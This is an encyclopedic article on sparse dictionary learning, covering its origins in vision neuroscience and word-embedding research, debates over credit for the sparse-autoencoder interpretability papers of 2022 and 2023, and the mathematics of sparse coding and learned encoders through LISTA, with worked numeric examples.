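# Sparse Dictionary Learning of Neural Network Features: Academic Predecessors, Credit and Novelty

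## What sparse dictionary learning does, and what is in dispute

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that search a large collection of vectors (lists of numbers) for a set of building blocks, called the dictionary, from which every vector can be rebuilt by adding up a few blocks. Neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to study vision, and computational linguists later applied it to the vectors that represent words. Since 2022 it has become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call it the field's most popular way of splitting up a network's internal states without labelled examples.

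Almost every component of the recent work has an older counterpart. This raises the questions of what the 2022 and 2023 papers added and whether they properly credited the older work.

### Activation vectors and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the current kind of language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. One important example is the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a small open model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Its residual stream has 512 numbers per token, and that of the larger Pythia-410M has 1,024.

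A natural first step in finding out what a vector contains is to read its numbers one at a time. In some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and this approach works well if a neuron is, for example, high on French text and near zero on everything else. Some neurons behave like that, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text, so an observer can learn very little from a high reading on it. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic.

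There is little reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word vectors. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read them by the inverse of M, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but can change every number in every vector. This symmetry breaks only where the network treats each number separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, which is why individual neurons might have a meaning. Larger units are no easier to interpret. Attention heads, the transformer components that move information between tokens, are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and some representations may extend across several layers.

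### A few directions out of many

The alternative is to read directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of the vector at once, and the working assumption is that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to one such pattern. Bricken and colleagues write the assumption as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector and b is an offset, the same for all inputs. Each dᵢ is a direction vector of length one, and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is present in x. For any given x, only a few fᵢ are above zero. The direction vectors are the atoms of the dictionary, and the list of coefficients fᵢ is the sparse code. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than x has dimensions, and undercomplete if it has fewer.

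Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, illustrate the idea with the word "apple", whose vector they break down into a weighted sum. The direction for mobile phones and IT has a weight of 0.22, the one for fruit 0.16, the one for organisms 0.11 and the one for desserts 0.09, which leaves 0.42 for everything else. The vector is a word embedding, so it is the same whether "apple" means the fruit or the computer company, and the sum separates the two meanings. The algorithm returns only numbered directions, which people then name by looking at the results. In this example, the largest share of the weight went to one or more directions labelled only "other".

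Sparse dictionary learning favours few coefficients because, when there are more atoms than dimensions, ordinary algebra gives no reason to prefer one way of building a vector over another. For example, given the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first atom plus 1.6 times the second. It is also 2 times the third, and infinitely many other mixtures work too. The usual way to choose is an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute coefficients. That sum is 2.8 for the two-atom answer and 2 for the one-atom answer, which is the lowest of all the exact solutions. The atoms need a fixed length for this to work. Otherwise an algorithm could double the length of an atom, halve its coefficient and lower the penalty without finding a better description. Cunningham and colleagues normalise their atoms for this reason.

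In the toy case the atoms were known. In dictionary learning they are not, and the algorithm has to find atoms and codes together by making the following quantity small over the whole collection:

Σₓ ( ‖x − b − Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ| )

The first term measures how far the sum is from x, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Atoms are informative because they are reused. If a dictionary has far fewer atoms than there are data vectors, a typical atom has to help rebuild many of them, and a person can then work out what the atom stands for from the inputs that share it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a large and sparse enough dictionary assigns one atom to each data point, which makes it uninformative.

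Older algorithms mostly search for each vector's code by making repeated small corrections. A sparse autoencoder instead uses an encoder, a function that computes the code in one pass. A linear decoder then rebuilds the vector from the code, and the decoder's columns are the atoms. The sparse autoencoder is one approach to the problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning.

None of this guarantees that the network itself uses the atoms. Bricken and colleagues are explicitly agnostic about whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or features are a convenient description after the fact.

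### Three communities

Vision researchers in the 1990s wanted to know why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, assumed that an image is a weighted sum of basic patterns, and that any one image needs only "a small number of descriptors out of a large set". Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, paid particular attention to codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Compressed sensing, a closely related problem in signal processing, is to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than the vector has entries. The matrix that produced the measurements is known in compressed sensing, whereas dictionary learning has to find the matrix as well. Elhage and colleagues note that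 the subject is called "sparse coding" in neuroscience, "dictionary learning" in computer science and "sparse frame design" in mathematics, which probably made earlier work harder to find.

Researchers in natural language processing came to the method through word embeddings. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute a vector for each word, often of 300 numbers, from the words that occur near it. These vectors work well as input to other software, but people cannot interpret them. For example, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, looked at the GloVe dimensions on which "mathematics" has its most extreme values, and the top words on one of them were "intelligence", "government", "foreign" and "security". These researchers wanted vectors that resembled the categories of linguistic theory and still performed well in tasks such as sorting texts by topic, and they borrowed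 openly from earlier work on sparse coding. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, took the idea of an overcomplete code from Olshausen and Field. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, remark that their optimisation problem "is just *sparse coding*". Olshausen himself was a co-author when Yun and colleagues moved from fixed word vectors to the layers of BERT, an early transformer.

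The interpretability researchers are the youngest group, and many of them came to the subject out of concern about AI safety. One centre is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose researchers publish long web articles in a series called the Transformer Circuits Thread. Another is a looser network around two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* appeared there in December 2022, with a warning that it was not a polished research product. The two groups knew of each other. Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, gave comments on the Conjecture report, and Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the report, later supervised Cunningham and colleagues' project. A member of that project wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams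 had followed the Conjecture report's lead, while admitting to not knowing how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

These researchers also reversed the role that neural activity usually plays in neuroscience, as Elhage and colleagues observe. Neuroscientists usually treat the activity of neurons as a sparse code for an image, whereas interpretability researchers treat it as a dense vector that needs decoding. The term "superposition" also took on a narrower meaning. Olshausen and Field, like Arora and colleagues, use it for a weighted sum, while Elhage and colleagues use it for a network representing more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

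### Dates

The table gives the works that matter most for questions of credit, by the date on which each first became public.

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Olshausen and Field | Sparse coding of photographs of natural scenes |
| June 2015 | Faruqui and colleagues | Sparse coding of word embeddings |
| January 2016 | Arora and colleagues | Sparse coding of word embeddings to separate word senses |
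| November 2017 | Subramanian and colleagues | A sparse autoencoder for word embeddings |
| 2018 | Arora and colleagues; Subramanian and colleagues | Formal publication of both papers |
| March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | One dictionary for all layers of BERT |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Superposition in very small artificial networks |
| December 2022 | Conjecture | Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data and a small language model |
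| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders on Pythia models |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer |

A complete list would start earlier and be much longer. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tabulates twelve works that extract interpretable codes from distributed representations, beginning with Ritter and Kohonen (1989).

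The month of publication matters for the last entries in the table. One reader who reviewed the Conjecture report confused the order of the papers, and another commenter had to point out that neither the report nor the paper by Cunningham and colleagues could reasonably count as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, since both came out first. The version of the Cunningham paper in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists Robert Huben first, so Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) and Cunningham and colleagues (2023) are the same work.

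### Five ways of being first

Nobody among the main authors claimed to have invented the mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues call their task equivalent to "the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning". Bricken and colleagues write of their equation that "this decomposition is not new", and Elhage and colleagues say that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea". Any dispute has to be about something more specific, and there are at least five things that a paper can be first to do:

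1. State an idea. Arora and colleagues proposed that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and one can assess that as a hypothesis whatever method they used to test it.
2. Supply an algorithm. Olshausen and Field gave a procedure for finding atoms and codes. A sparse autoencoder is another procedure for the same problem.
3. Apply an existing method to a new object. The equation can stay as it was while x changes from a patch of a photograph to a word embedding, and from there to a layer of a transformer.
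4. Demonstrate something convincingly. Researchers have planted known atoms in synthetic data and tried to recover them, asked human judges whether the words on a dimension belong together, and edited activations to see whether the model's output changes as predicted.
5. Scale it up. Subramanian and colleagues trained on 15,000 word vectors with 1,000 hidden units. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, with up to 131,072 atoms.

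Elhage and colleagues write that they are not aware of anyone having "unambiguously demonstrated" feature superposition in neural networks before. Arora and colleagues had the idea in 2016, but this does not rebut the claim, which is about demonstration. A critic would have to show that the tests Arora and colleagues ran on their own hypothesis already amounted to an unambiguous demonstration, and it is fair to ask whether they did.

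Faruqui and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work had obtained overcomplete word vectors that are "sparse and categorical". They cite sparse word vectors by Murphy and colleagues from 2012, so their claim to novelty depends on the vectors also being overcomplete and categorical. Crediting them with the first sparse word vectors drops those qualifiers and overstates their claim.

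Demonstration is the hardest of the five to judge because the standard for what convinces people changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality measures give broadly similar scores for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Good scores are therefore weaker evidence about what a model has learned than they would have seemed in 2023.

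### Three ways of getting credit wrong

The most obvious fault is failing to cite earlier work, which can come from ignorance as easily as from bad faith. One example of ignorance appears in the comments under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a forum post about the work of Cunningham and colleagues. One of the authors said there seemed to be little prior work beyond that of Yun and colleagues, then conceded having seen almost none of the papers under discussion, which suggested "a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add more background to the paper.

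Authors can also cite a work without describing it. Elhage and colleagues discuss the strategy of finding an overcomplete set of directions in an already trained network, write that "This approach has been explored by some prior work," and attach references. Readers learn that someone tried the approach, but not on what kind of network or how well it worked. Elsewhere in the paper, Elhage and colleagues name Arora and colleagues as the earliest source they know of for superposition in artificial networks and explain what that work proposed, so the fault does not extend to the whole paper. A proper description can take one sentence, as when Cunningham and colleagues accurately say that Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to all residual stream layers of a language model simultaneously.

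Describing a work wrongly is harder to spot, because the citation can look like generous credit. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says that a series of works "recently" proposed sparse autoencoders for finding the feature dictionaries of language models, and includes among them Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, Faruqui and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Yun and colleagues. None of these four used a sparse autoencoder, and Olshausen and Field decomposed photographs. The list omits Subramanian and colleagues, who did train a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings. Klindt and colleagues make this kind of mistake even in a survey written to connect the communities. They say that Zhang and colleagues applied sparse coding in 2019 to context-dependent vectors from models like BERT, but Yun and colleagues, who built directly on that work, describe it as dealing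 with ordinary word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word.

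## Sparse coding of natural images: the objective and the algorithm

For each small patch of a photograph, Olshausen and Field's program searched for a few patterns that add up to the patch, rather than using a trained encoder to find them. After every hundred patches, it adjusted the patterns a little. They wanted to explain the simple cells of V1, the primary visual cortex. Each simple cell has a receptive field, the arrangement of light and dark that makes it respond. Physiologists had found that these fields cover a small part of the view (localised), are elongated at a particular angle (oriented) and respond to detail of a certain size, for example to narrow stripes but not to broad ones (bandpass).

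### From Barlow and Field to a cost function

The idea that neurons might use a sparse code predates Olshausen and Field's work. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, credits Horace Barlow with proposing in 1972, roughly, that only a few neurons respond strongly to any one input. David Field showed in 1987 that natural scenes have regular spatial statistics, and in 1994 that filters resembling V1 cells give sparse responses to such scenes. Graham is writing a book with Field and so is not neutral, but Olshausen and Field had already cited Barlow for the aim of a low-entropy code and Field's papers for the sparse structure of images.

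Field had started from V1-like filters and found that their responses to natural images were sparse. In 1996, Olshausen and Field reversed this approach by starting from random patterns, imposing sparseness, and checking whether V1-like patterns would emerge.

Several earlier attempts had relied on principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. On patches of 8 × 8 pixels, it produces patterns that spread over the whole patch, most of which do not resemble any known receptive field. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) explain that principal component analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, while characterising a line or an edge requires the joint statistics of at least three. To demonstrate this, they generated new pictures that matched the statistics of a picture of squiggly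 lines. The lines disappeared when they matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels, but remained when they matched those of 3 × 3 blocks.

They therefore needed a cost that depends on more than pairs. With x for the patch, dᵢ for the patterns (the atoms) and fᵢ for the coefficients, they minimised

E = ‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(fᵢ/σᵢ)

The squared error and λ have the same roles as in the formula for activation vectors. S penalizes each coefficient according to its size relative to the scale σᵢ. Olshausen and Field tried −exp(−f²), log(1 + f²) and |f| for S(f), and got qualitatively similar results with all three. Choosing |f| gives the L1 penalty, but the photograph results that made the method famous, published in *Nature*, used log(1 + f²).

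For a given sum of squares, all three costs favour codes with few nonzero coefficients. For example, two coefficients of 1 have the same sum of squares as a single coefficient of 1.41. Under |f| the costs are 2 for the pair and 1.41 for the single coefficient, and under log(1 + f²) they are 1.39 and 1.10. A squared cost would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour the sparser code.

### The inner search and the outer update

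The program has two loops. The inner loop holds the atoms fixed and adjusts the coefficients for one patch. Up to constant factors, each step changes fᵢ in proportion to

dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ) fⱼ − (λ/σᵢ) S′(fᵢ/σᵢ)

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so dᵢ·x is large if the atom dᵢ resembles the patch x. The sum over j subtracts what the active atoms already account for, so overlapping atoms compete. S′, the slope of the sparsity penalty, pushes the coefficient towards zero.

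The competition keeps unneeded atoms switched off. For the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the vector (1.2, 1.6) used above, the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so using them directly as coefficients would switch on all three atoms. But once the third coefficient has reached 2, subtracting the third atom's contribution leaves nothing for the first atom (1.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0) or the second (1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0) to represent.

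The outer loop keeps the coefficients that the search has found and moves each atom a small step in proportion to the average, over a batch of patches, of

fᵢ (x − Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ)

The update to each atom is proportional to its coefficient times the part of the patch that the sum missed. An active atom therefore takes on a bit of what was missing, while an atom that was inactive on every patch stays the same. Neuroscientists call such a rule Hebbian, because the change in a connection depends only on the activity at its two ends. Olshausen and Field point out that a network with only local connections could carry out both loops, which was important for a theory about the brain.

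They also kept rescaling the atoms so that every coefficient had the same variance. Without this step, the algorithm could lower the sparsity penalty by making the atoms larger and the coefficients smaller. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, trace the need for this rescaling to a shortcut in the algorithm, which uses only the most probable code for each patch and ignores the spread of other codes around it. Minimising E over the coefficients finds the most probable code if the patch contains Gaussian noise and each coefficient is usually near zero and occasionally large. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution over each coefficient, which has a sharp peak at zero. George Harpur had pointed out this probabilistic interpretation to Olshausen and Field by 1996.

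### What the photographs yielded

The training data were ten 512 × 512 pixel pictures of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field first filtered the pictures because coarse structure would otherwise have dominated the squared error. They then trained 192 atoms, starting from random values, on 16 × 16 pixel patches. The atoms stabilized after about 4,000 updates, using roughly 400,000 patches.

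The vast majority of the atoms were localised, oriented and selective for different scales, though some that captured the coarsest structure were not localised. They matched simple cells in the cortex well but not exactly. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), against about 1.5 for simple cells, and were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2 for simple cells. The code left out 10% of the variance in the images.

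Training also made the code sparser. Kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, rose from 7 to 20. Olshausen and Field note that the coefficients have positive kurtosis even at the start, when the atoms are random, because the inner search makes any code sparser. A sparse code alone is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are good.

A stronger test used artificial images with known components: single pixels, gratings, and Gabor functions (small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges). The algorithm recovered the components each time, including the overlapping Gabor functions. Conjecture's researchers ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders in 2022.

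Olshausen and Field concluded that faithful reconstruction and sparseness are together enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They left other properties open, such as sensitivity to the direction of movement. Their claim to novelty was that no earlier learning algorithm had produced a full set of patterns with all three spatial properties, though they added that several other recent algorithms seemed to have the potential to do so. One of these was independent component analysis. According to Graham, Tony Bell and Terry Sejnowski developed it independently from the same basic idea, to separate mixed signals. *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes* (Olshausen, 1996) showed a formal relationship between independent component analysis and Olshausen and Field's algorithm. However, the usual form of independent component analysis allows only as many atoms as dimensions.

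### More atoms than dimensions

It is unclear from the published numbers whether the 1996 dictionary was overcomplete. It had 192 atoms for 16 × 16 patches, which have 256 pixels, but filtering had reduced the number of meaningful dimensions. The workshop paper used 144 atoms for patches of 144 pixels. At that stage, Olshausen and Field presented overcompleteness as something the algorithm allows.

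In 1997 Olshausen and Field considered what overcompleteness would mean for the brain. When atoms overlap and outnumber the input dimensions, sparse coding uses only the atoms needed to represent a given image. A unit's activity then depends on the units it competes with as well as on how well its own atom matches the image, so it is not a linear function of the image.

The three atoms above show the effect. The exact code with the smallest L1 norm is 1.2 times the first atom for the input (1.2, 0) and 1.6 times the second for (0, 1.6). For the combined input (1.2, 1.6), it uses only the third atom, whereas a linear response would use the first two with the same coefficients as before. Real simple cells deviate weakly from linearity, and Olshausen and Field offered this kind of competition between atoms as a potential explanation.

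*Optimal compensation for neuron loss* notes that the visual cortex contains many more neurons than its input has dimensions, which gives some support to the idea that the cortex uses an overcomplete code. Lewicki and Olshausen found that, for patches of 12 × 12 pixels, a dictionary with twice as many atoms as pixels covered positions, orientations and scales more densely than one with as many atoms as pixels. Such experiments were slow at the time because the inner search typically needed five to ten steps for each patch. Training took about 12 hours on a 200 MHz processor.

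Not everybody accepts efficient coding as an account of V1. Zhaoping (2014), in *V1 and information coding*, argues that most of the redundancy in visual input lies in pairwise statistics and that the retina already removes much of it, which would leave much less for V1 to remove. The algorithm does not depend on this account of V1, and people soon used it on other data.

Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, applied an improved version of the 1996 algorithm to speech. They report that the original tended to break down when the noise was low or the dictionary very overcomplete, and they replaced its shortcut with a better approximation. On speech segments of 64 samples, 128 learned atoms used 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for 128 standard sine waves.

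### When L1 finds the true code

Meanwhile, signal-processing researchers had come to the inner problem in a different way. Chen and Donoho (1995), in *Examples of basis pursuit*, took the dictionary as given and chose, from the many possible decompositions of a signal, the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. They called this method basis pursuit. The dictionaries were collections of waveforms that engineers had designed, with names such as "chirplets" and "warplets" (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001, *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*). Lewicki and Olshausen call their own inner problem, with squared error and an L1 penalty, "formally equivalent" to the version of basis pursuit for noisy signals. Both lines of work therefore search for coefficients, but Olshausen and Field also learned the atoms.

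For learning the atoms, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, supplied what became a standard algorithm. K-SVD also alternates between codes and atoms, but it takes the atoms one at a time. For each atom it does the following:

1. Collect the data vectors whose codes use the atom.
2. Subtract from them everything that the other atoms contribute.
3. Find the one direction, and one coefficient per vector, that best fit what is left. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, gives the answer directly.

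K-SVD therefore moves each atom directly to its best current position, whereas Olshausen and Field's rule moves it by a small step. K-SVD generalises k-means, a common way to sort data into clusters, in which each data vector uses exactly one atom with a coefficient of 1. Neither K-SVD nor the 1996 algorithm is guaranteed to find the best dictionary. The joint problem is not convex, so either algorithm can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

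Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, added conditions under which the search for the code is guaranteed to succeed. The most direct search minimises the number of non-zero coefficients, but this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Image Reconstruction Using Analysis Model Prior* explains that the popular alternative is to minimise the L1 norm. *Maximal Dependence Capturing as a Principle of Sensory Processing* credits David Donoho, and independently Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao, with showing that a sparseness constraint can single out a unique solution.

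The simplest such condition uses the coherence μ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms of length one. If k atoms make up a vector and

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then their code is the only one that sparse, and minimising the L1 cost among the exact codes finds it. The true code must therefore be sparse, and the atoms must overlap little. When there is a small amount of noise, similar results keep the error in the code to a fixed multiple of the noise level.

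For vectors of 512 numbers, the size of Pythia-70M's residual stream, any set of 2,048 atoms has a coherence of at least about 0.038, so at best the formula guarantees recovery only when 13 or fewer atoms are active. But this is a worst-case bound. Mathematicians have proved that, for suitable random dictionaries, L1 has a high probability of recovering codes with many more active atoms.

These theorems also assume that the dictionary is known. Lewicki and Sejnowski tested the harder case, where the dictionary must be learned, using points in a plane that they had generated from three or four known directions. Their program found the right directions, usually in fewer than 20 iterations. But they warned that even with the right directions, separating the original sources would be imperfect, because squeezing them into fewer dimensions loses information. This matters for Klindt and colleagues,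 who rely on compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can recover a neural network's features. Their argument requires the features to be sparse enough and their directions to be suitably arranged, and we can't simply assume either.

### A worked example

If a dictionary has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the true code of the signal (1.2, 1.6) is 2 times the third atom, then minimizing the L1 norm recovers that code. Its L1 norm is 2, while coding the signal with the first two atoms gives 2.8. With the same dictionary, L1 minimization can also fail to recover the true code.

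Now suppose that the first and second atoms are both present with a coefficient of 1, which gives x = (1, 1). If t is the coefficient of the third atom, every exact code has the coefficients 1 − 0.6t, 1 − 0.8t and t. As t grows from zero, the first two coefficients together shrink by 1.4 for each unit of t, so the total cost falls by 0.4 per unit. This continues until the second coefficient reaches zero at t = 1.25, after which the cost rises again. The exact codes with only two active atoms are:

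| Code for (1, 1) | L1 cost |
|---|---|
| 1 × first + 1 × second (the true code) | 2 |
| 0.25 × first + 1.25 × third | 1.5 |
| 1.67 × third − 0.33 × second | 2 |

Minimizing the L1 penalty selects the code with a penalty of 1.5, so recovery fails: this code replaces one of the correct atoms with a wrong one. Minimizing the number of active atoms would not have identified the correct code either, because all three codes use two.

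The failure is consistent with the theorem. The second and third atoms have a dot product of 0.8, so μ = 0.8 and the bound is (1 + 1.25)/2 = 1.125. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery only for vectors made from a single atom. Recovery can still succeed when the condition is not met. If the third atom is (0.6, −0.8) instead, μ is still 0.8, but the true code for (1, 1) now has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

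Learning the atoms can make the problem worse. If the first two atoms often occur together in equal amounts, a new atom at (0.71, 0.71) would represent (1, 1) with a penalty of only 1.41. The objective then favors merging two separate causes into one atom, and someone inspecting that atom could easily mistake the combination for a single feature.

So far the code has had to be exact. When E includes |f| as an L1 penalty, it shrinks coefficients even when the code uses the right atom. The best coefficient for (1.2, 1.6) becomes 2 − λ/2 instead of 2, because going slightly below 2 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

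### What the autoencoders of 2023 kept

Olshausen and Field's E is the sparse autoencoder loss of 2023 if S(f) is |f|, every σᵢ is 1 and the weighted sum of atoms includes a constant offset. Both then combine squared reconstruction error with a λ-weighted L1 penalty. The methods control the size of the atoms differently. Cunningham and colleagues fix every atom's length at one, whereas Olshausen and Field equalised the variance of the coefficients. The 2023 autoencoder also doesn't allow negative coefficients.

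A one-pass encoder replaces the inner search and can only approximate its step-by-step competition between overlapping atoms. But a better encoder would not fix the failure in the worked example, because the objective causes it. Given those three atoms, the vector (1, 1) and a small λ, even a perfect encoder would return coefficients close to 0.25, 0 and 1.25.

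## The encoder: from iterative search to sparse autoencoders

Searching for each code separately is slow. In the mid-2000s, computer vision researchers wanted sparse codes for recognising objects in images, and a single image can contain thousands of patches, so they trained functions that predict the code in one pass. The sparse autoencoders of 2023 have an encoder of this kind. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls such an autoencoder "an amortized approximation to sparse coding", meaning that training takes a lot of computation once, and encoding each later input then takes little.

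### The search that an encoder replaces

The search that these encoders resemble most is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, took it as their starting point. If D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, each step of ISTA replaces the current code f with

h( f + Dᵀ(x − D f) / L )

As in Olshausen and Field's inner loop, Dᵀ(x − D f) compares each atom with the part of x that the current code f doesn't reconstruct. The constant L keeps the steps small enough to be stable. The function h then moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/(2L), or sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that.

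This example again uses the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with x = (1.2, 1.6), λ = 0.2 and L = 2. The first step from zero gives the code (0.55, 0.75, 0.95), which uses all three atoms. Each later step raises the third coefficient by about 0.01 and lowers the other two by slightly less. The search takes nearly a hundred steps to reach (0, 0, 1.9), which minimizes the objective. Gregor and LeCun note that even FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA, may need several dozen steps to find an accurate code.

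### Learned encoders from 2006 to 2011

In 2006 Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained a linear encoder W and a linear decoder D together. Up to a constant factor, they minimised

‖z − W x‖² + ‖x − D s(z)‖²

Here z is a code that the program can adjust freely, and s is a logistic function that maps each entry of z to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold of s follows the average input of each unit, so every unit is close to zero on most images. For each patch, the program started from the encoder's output W x, improved z by a short search, and then adjusted W and D to fit the improved z. After the first few thousand patches, the search took only four steps on average. After training, the program could use the encoder without the search.

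Training 200 units on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels took less than half an hour and produced localised, oriented patterns like those of Olshausen and Field. The rows of the encoder came out nearly identical to the columns of the decoder, up to a scale factor, although nothing in the method forced them to match. Ranzato and colleagues also considered dropping the free code and training the system as an ordinary autoencoder, but this failed because their logistic function was almost always close to 0 or 1, where it is nearly flat and passes hardly any training signal back to the encoder.

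In 2007, Honglak Lee, Chaitanya Ekanadham and Andrew Ng used a different network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model with one visible and one hidden layer. They added a penalty that pulled the average activity of each hidden unit towards a small target. When they stacked two such layers, many units in the upper layer responded to corners and angles, like some cells in V2, the visual area after V1.

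Ng put a similar penalty into an ordinary autoencoder in lecture notes for a Stanford course, which O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite as an early source for the architecture. The encoder is a matrix, a bias and a logistic function. If ρ is the target, for example 0.05, and ρ̂ is a unit's average activity over the training data, the penalty for that unit is

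ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

This is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ and grows in both directions, without limit as ρ̂ approaches zero, so a unit that never switches on is heavily penalized. The L1 penalty does not discourage inactivity, and Bricken and colleagues found that some of their units stopped activating during training. They periodically reset the encoder weights of these dead units to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

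The closest early relative of the 2023 loss comes from Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*. Their method, Predictive Sparse Decomposition, minimises

‖x − D f‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ| + α ‖f − F(x)‖²

The first two terms are the sparse coding objective with an L1 penalty. The third keeps the code f close to the output of the encoder F(x) = G tanh(W x + b), where G holds one adjustable gain per unit. The atoms are rescaled to length one after every update.

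Kavukcuoglu and colleagues considered both extremes of α. When α is zero, the encoder has no influence, and the method resembles Olshausen and Field's. As α goes to infinity, f has to equal F(x), and the method becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its hidden layer. Replacing tanh with a function that sets negative values to zero, and adding an offset, gives the autoencoder of 2023. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report that their autoencoder version worked well when the code was about as long as the input, but that a finite α gave better features for highly overcomplete codes. Bricken and colleagues later used up to 256 times as many atoms as dimensions, so this result was a warning about the setting interpretability researchers would care about. It is not strong evidence, since the paper gives no figures for the comparison and used a different encoder.

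The encoder was over 100 times as fast as an exact search, but not very accurate. On patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the difference between its codes and the exact ones had about half the power of the exact codes. Still, a program that sorted photographs into 101 kinds of object did slightly better with the encoder's codes than with the exact ones. The encoder's codes also changed less from one video frame to the next. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, suggests that this is because the third term keeps the codes computable by a smooth function, whereas exact codes can change abruptly when the input changes a little. So there was already a case for a weak encoder in 2008, though it rested on how well the codes worked for recognition.

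### LISTA

Gregor and LeCun thought the 2008 encoder was too simple. One problem was tanh, which is steepest near zero and so rarely produces values close to zero. The more serious problem was that the encoder computes each unit independently. If two atoms are edges at nearly the same angle, an image of one edge switches on both units. An iterative search avoids this because an active atom reduces the activation of similar atoms.

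Their solution was to turn a few steps of ISTA into the layers of a network. Rearranging the ISTA step gives

f ← h( W x + S f ), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of S off the diagonal are the dot products between atoms with a minus sign, so an active atom inhibits the atoms that overlap with it. In LISTA, or learned ISTA, the number of steps is fixed in advance and training chooses W, S and the thresholds in h. The dictionary stays fixed during this training. For each patch, a slow search first computes the best code, and the network learns to reproduce it.

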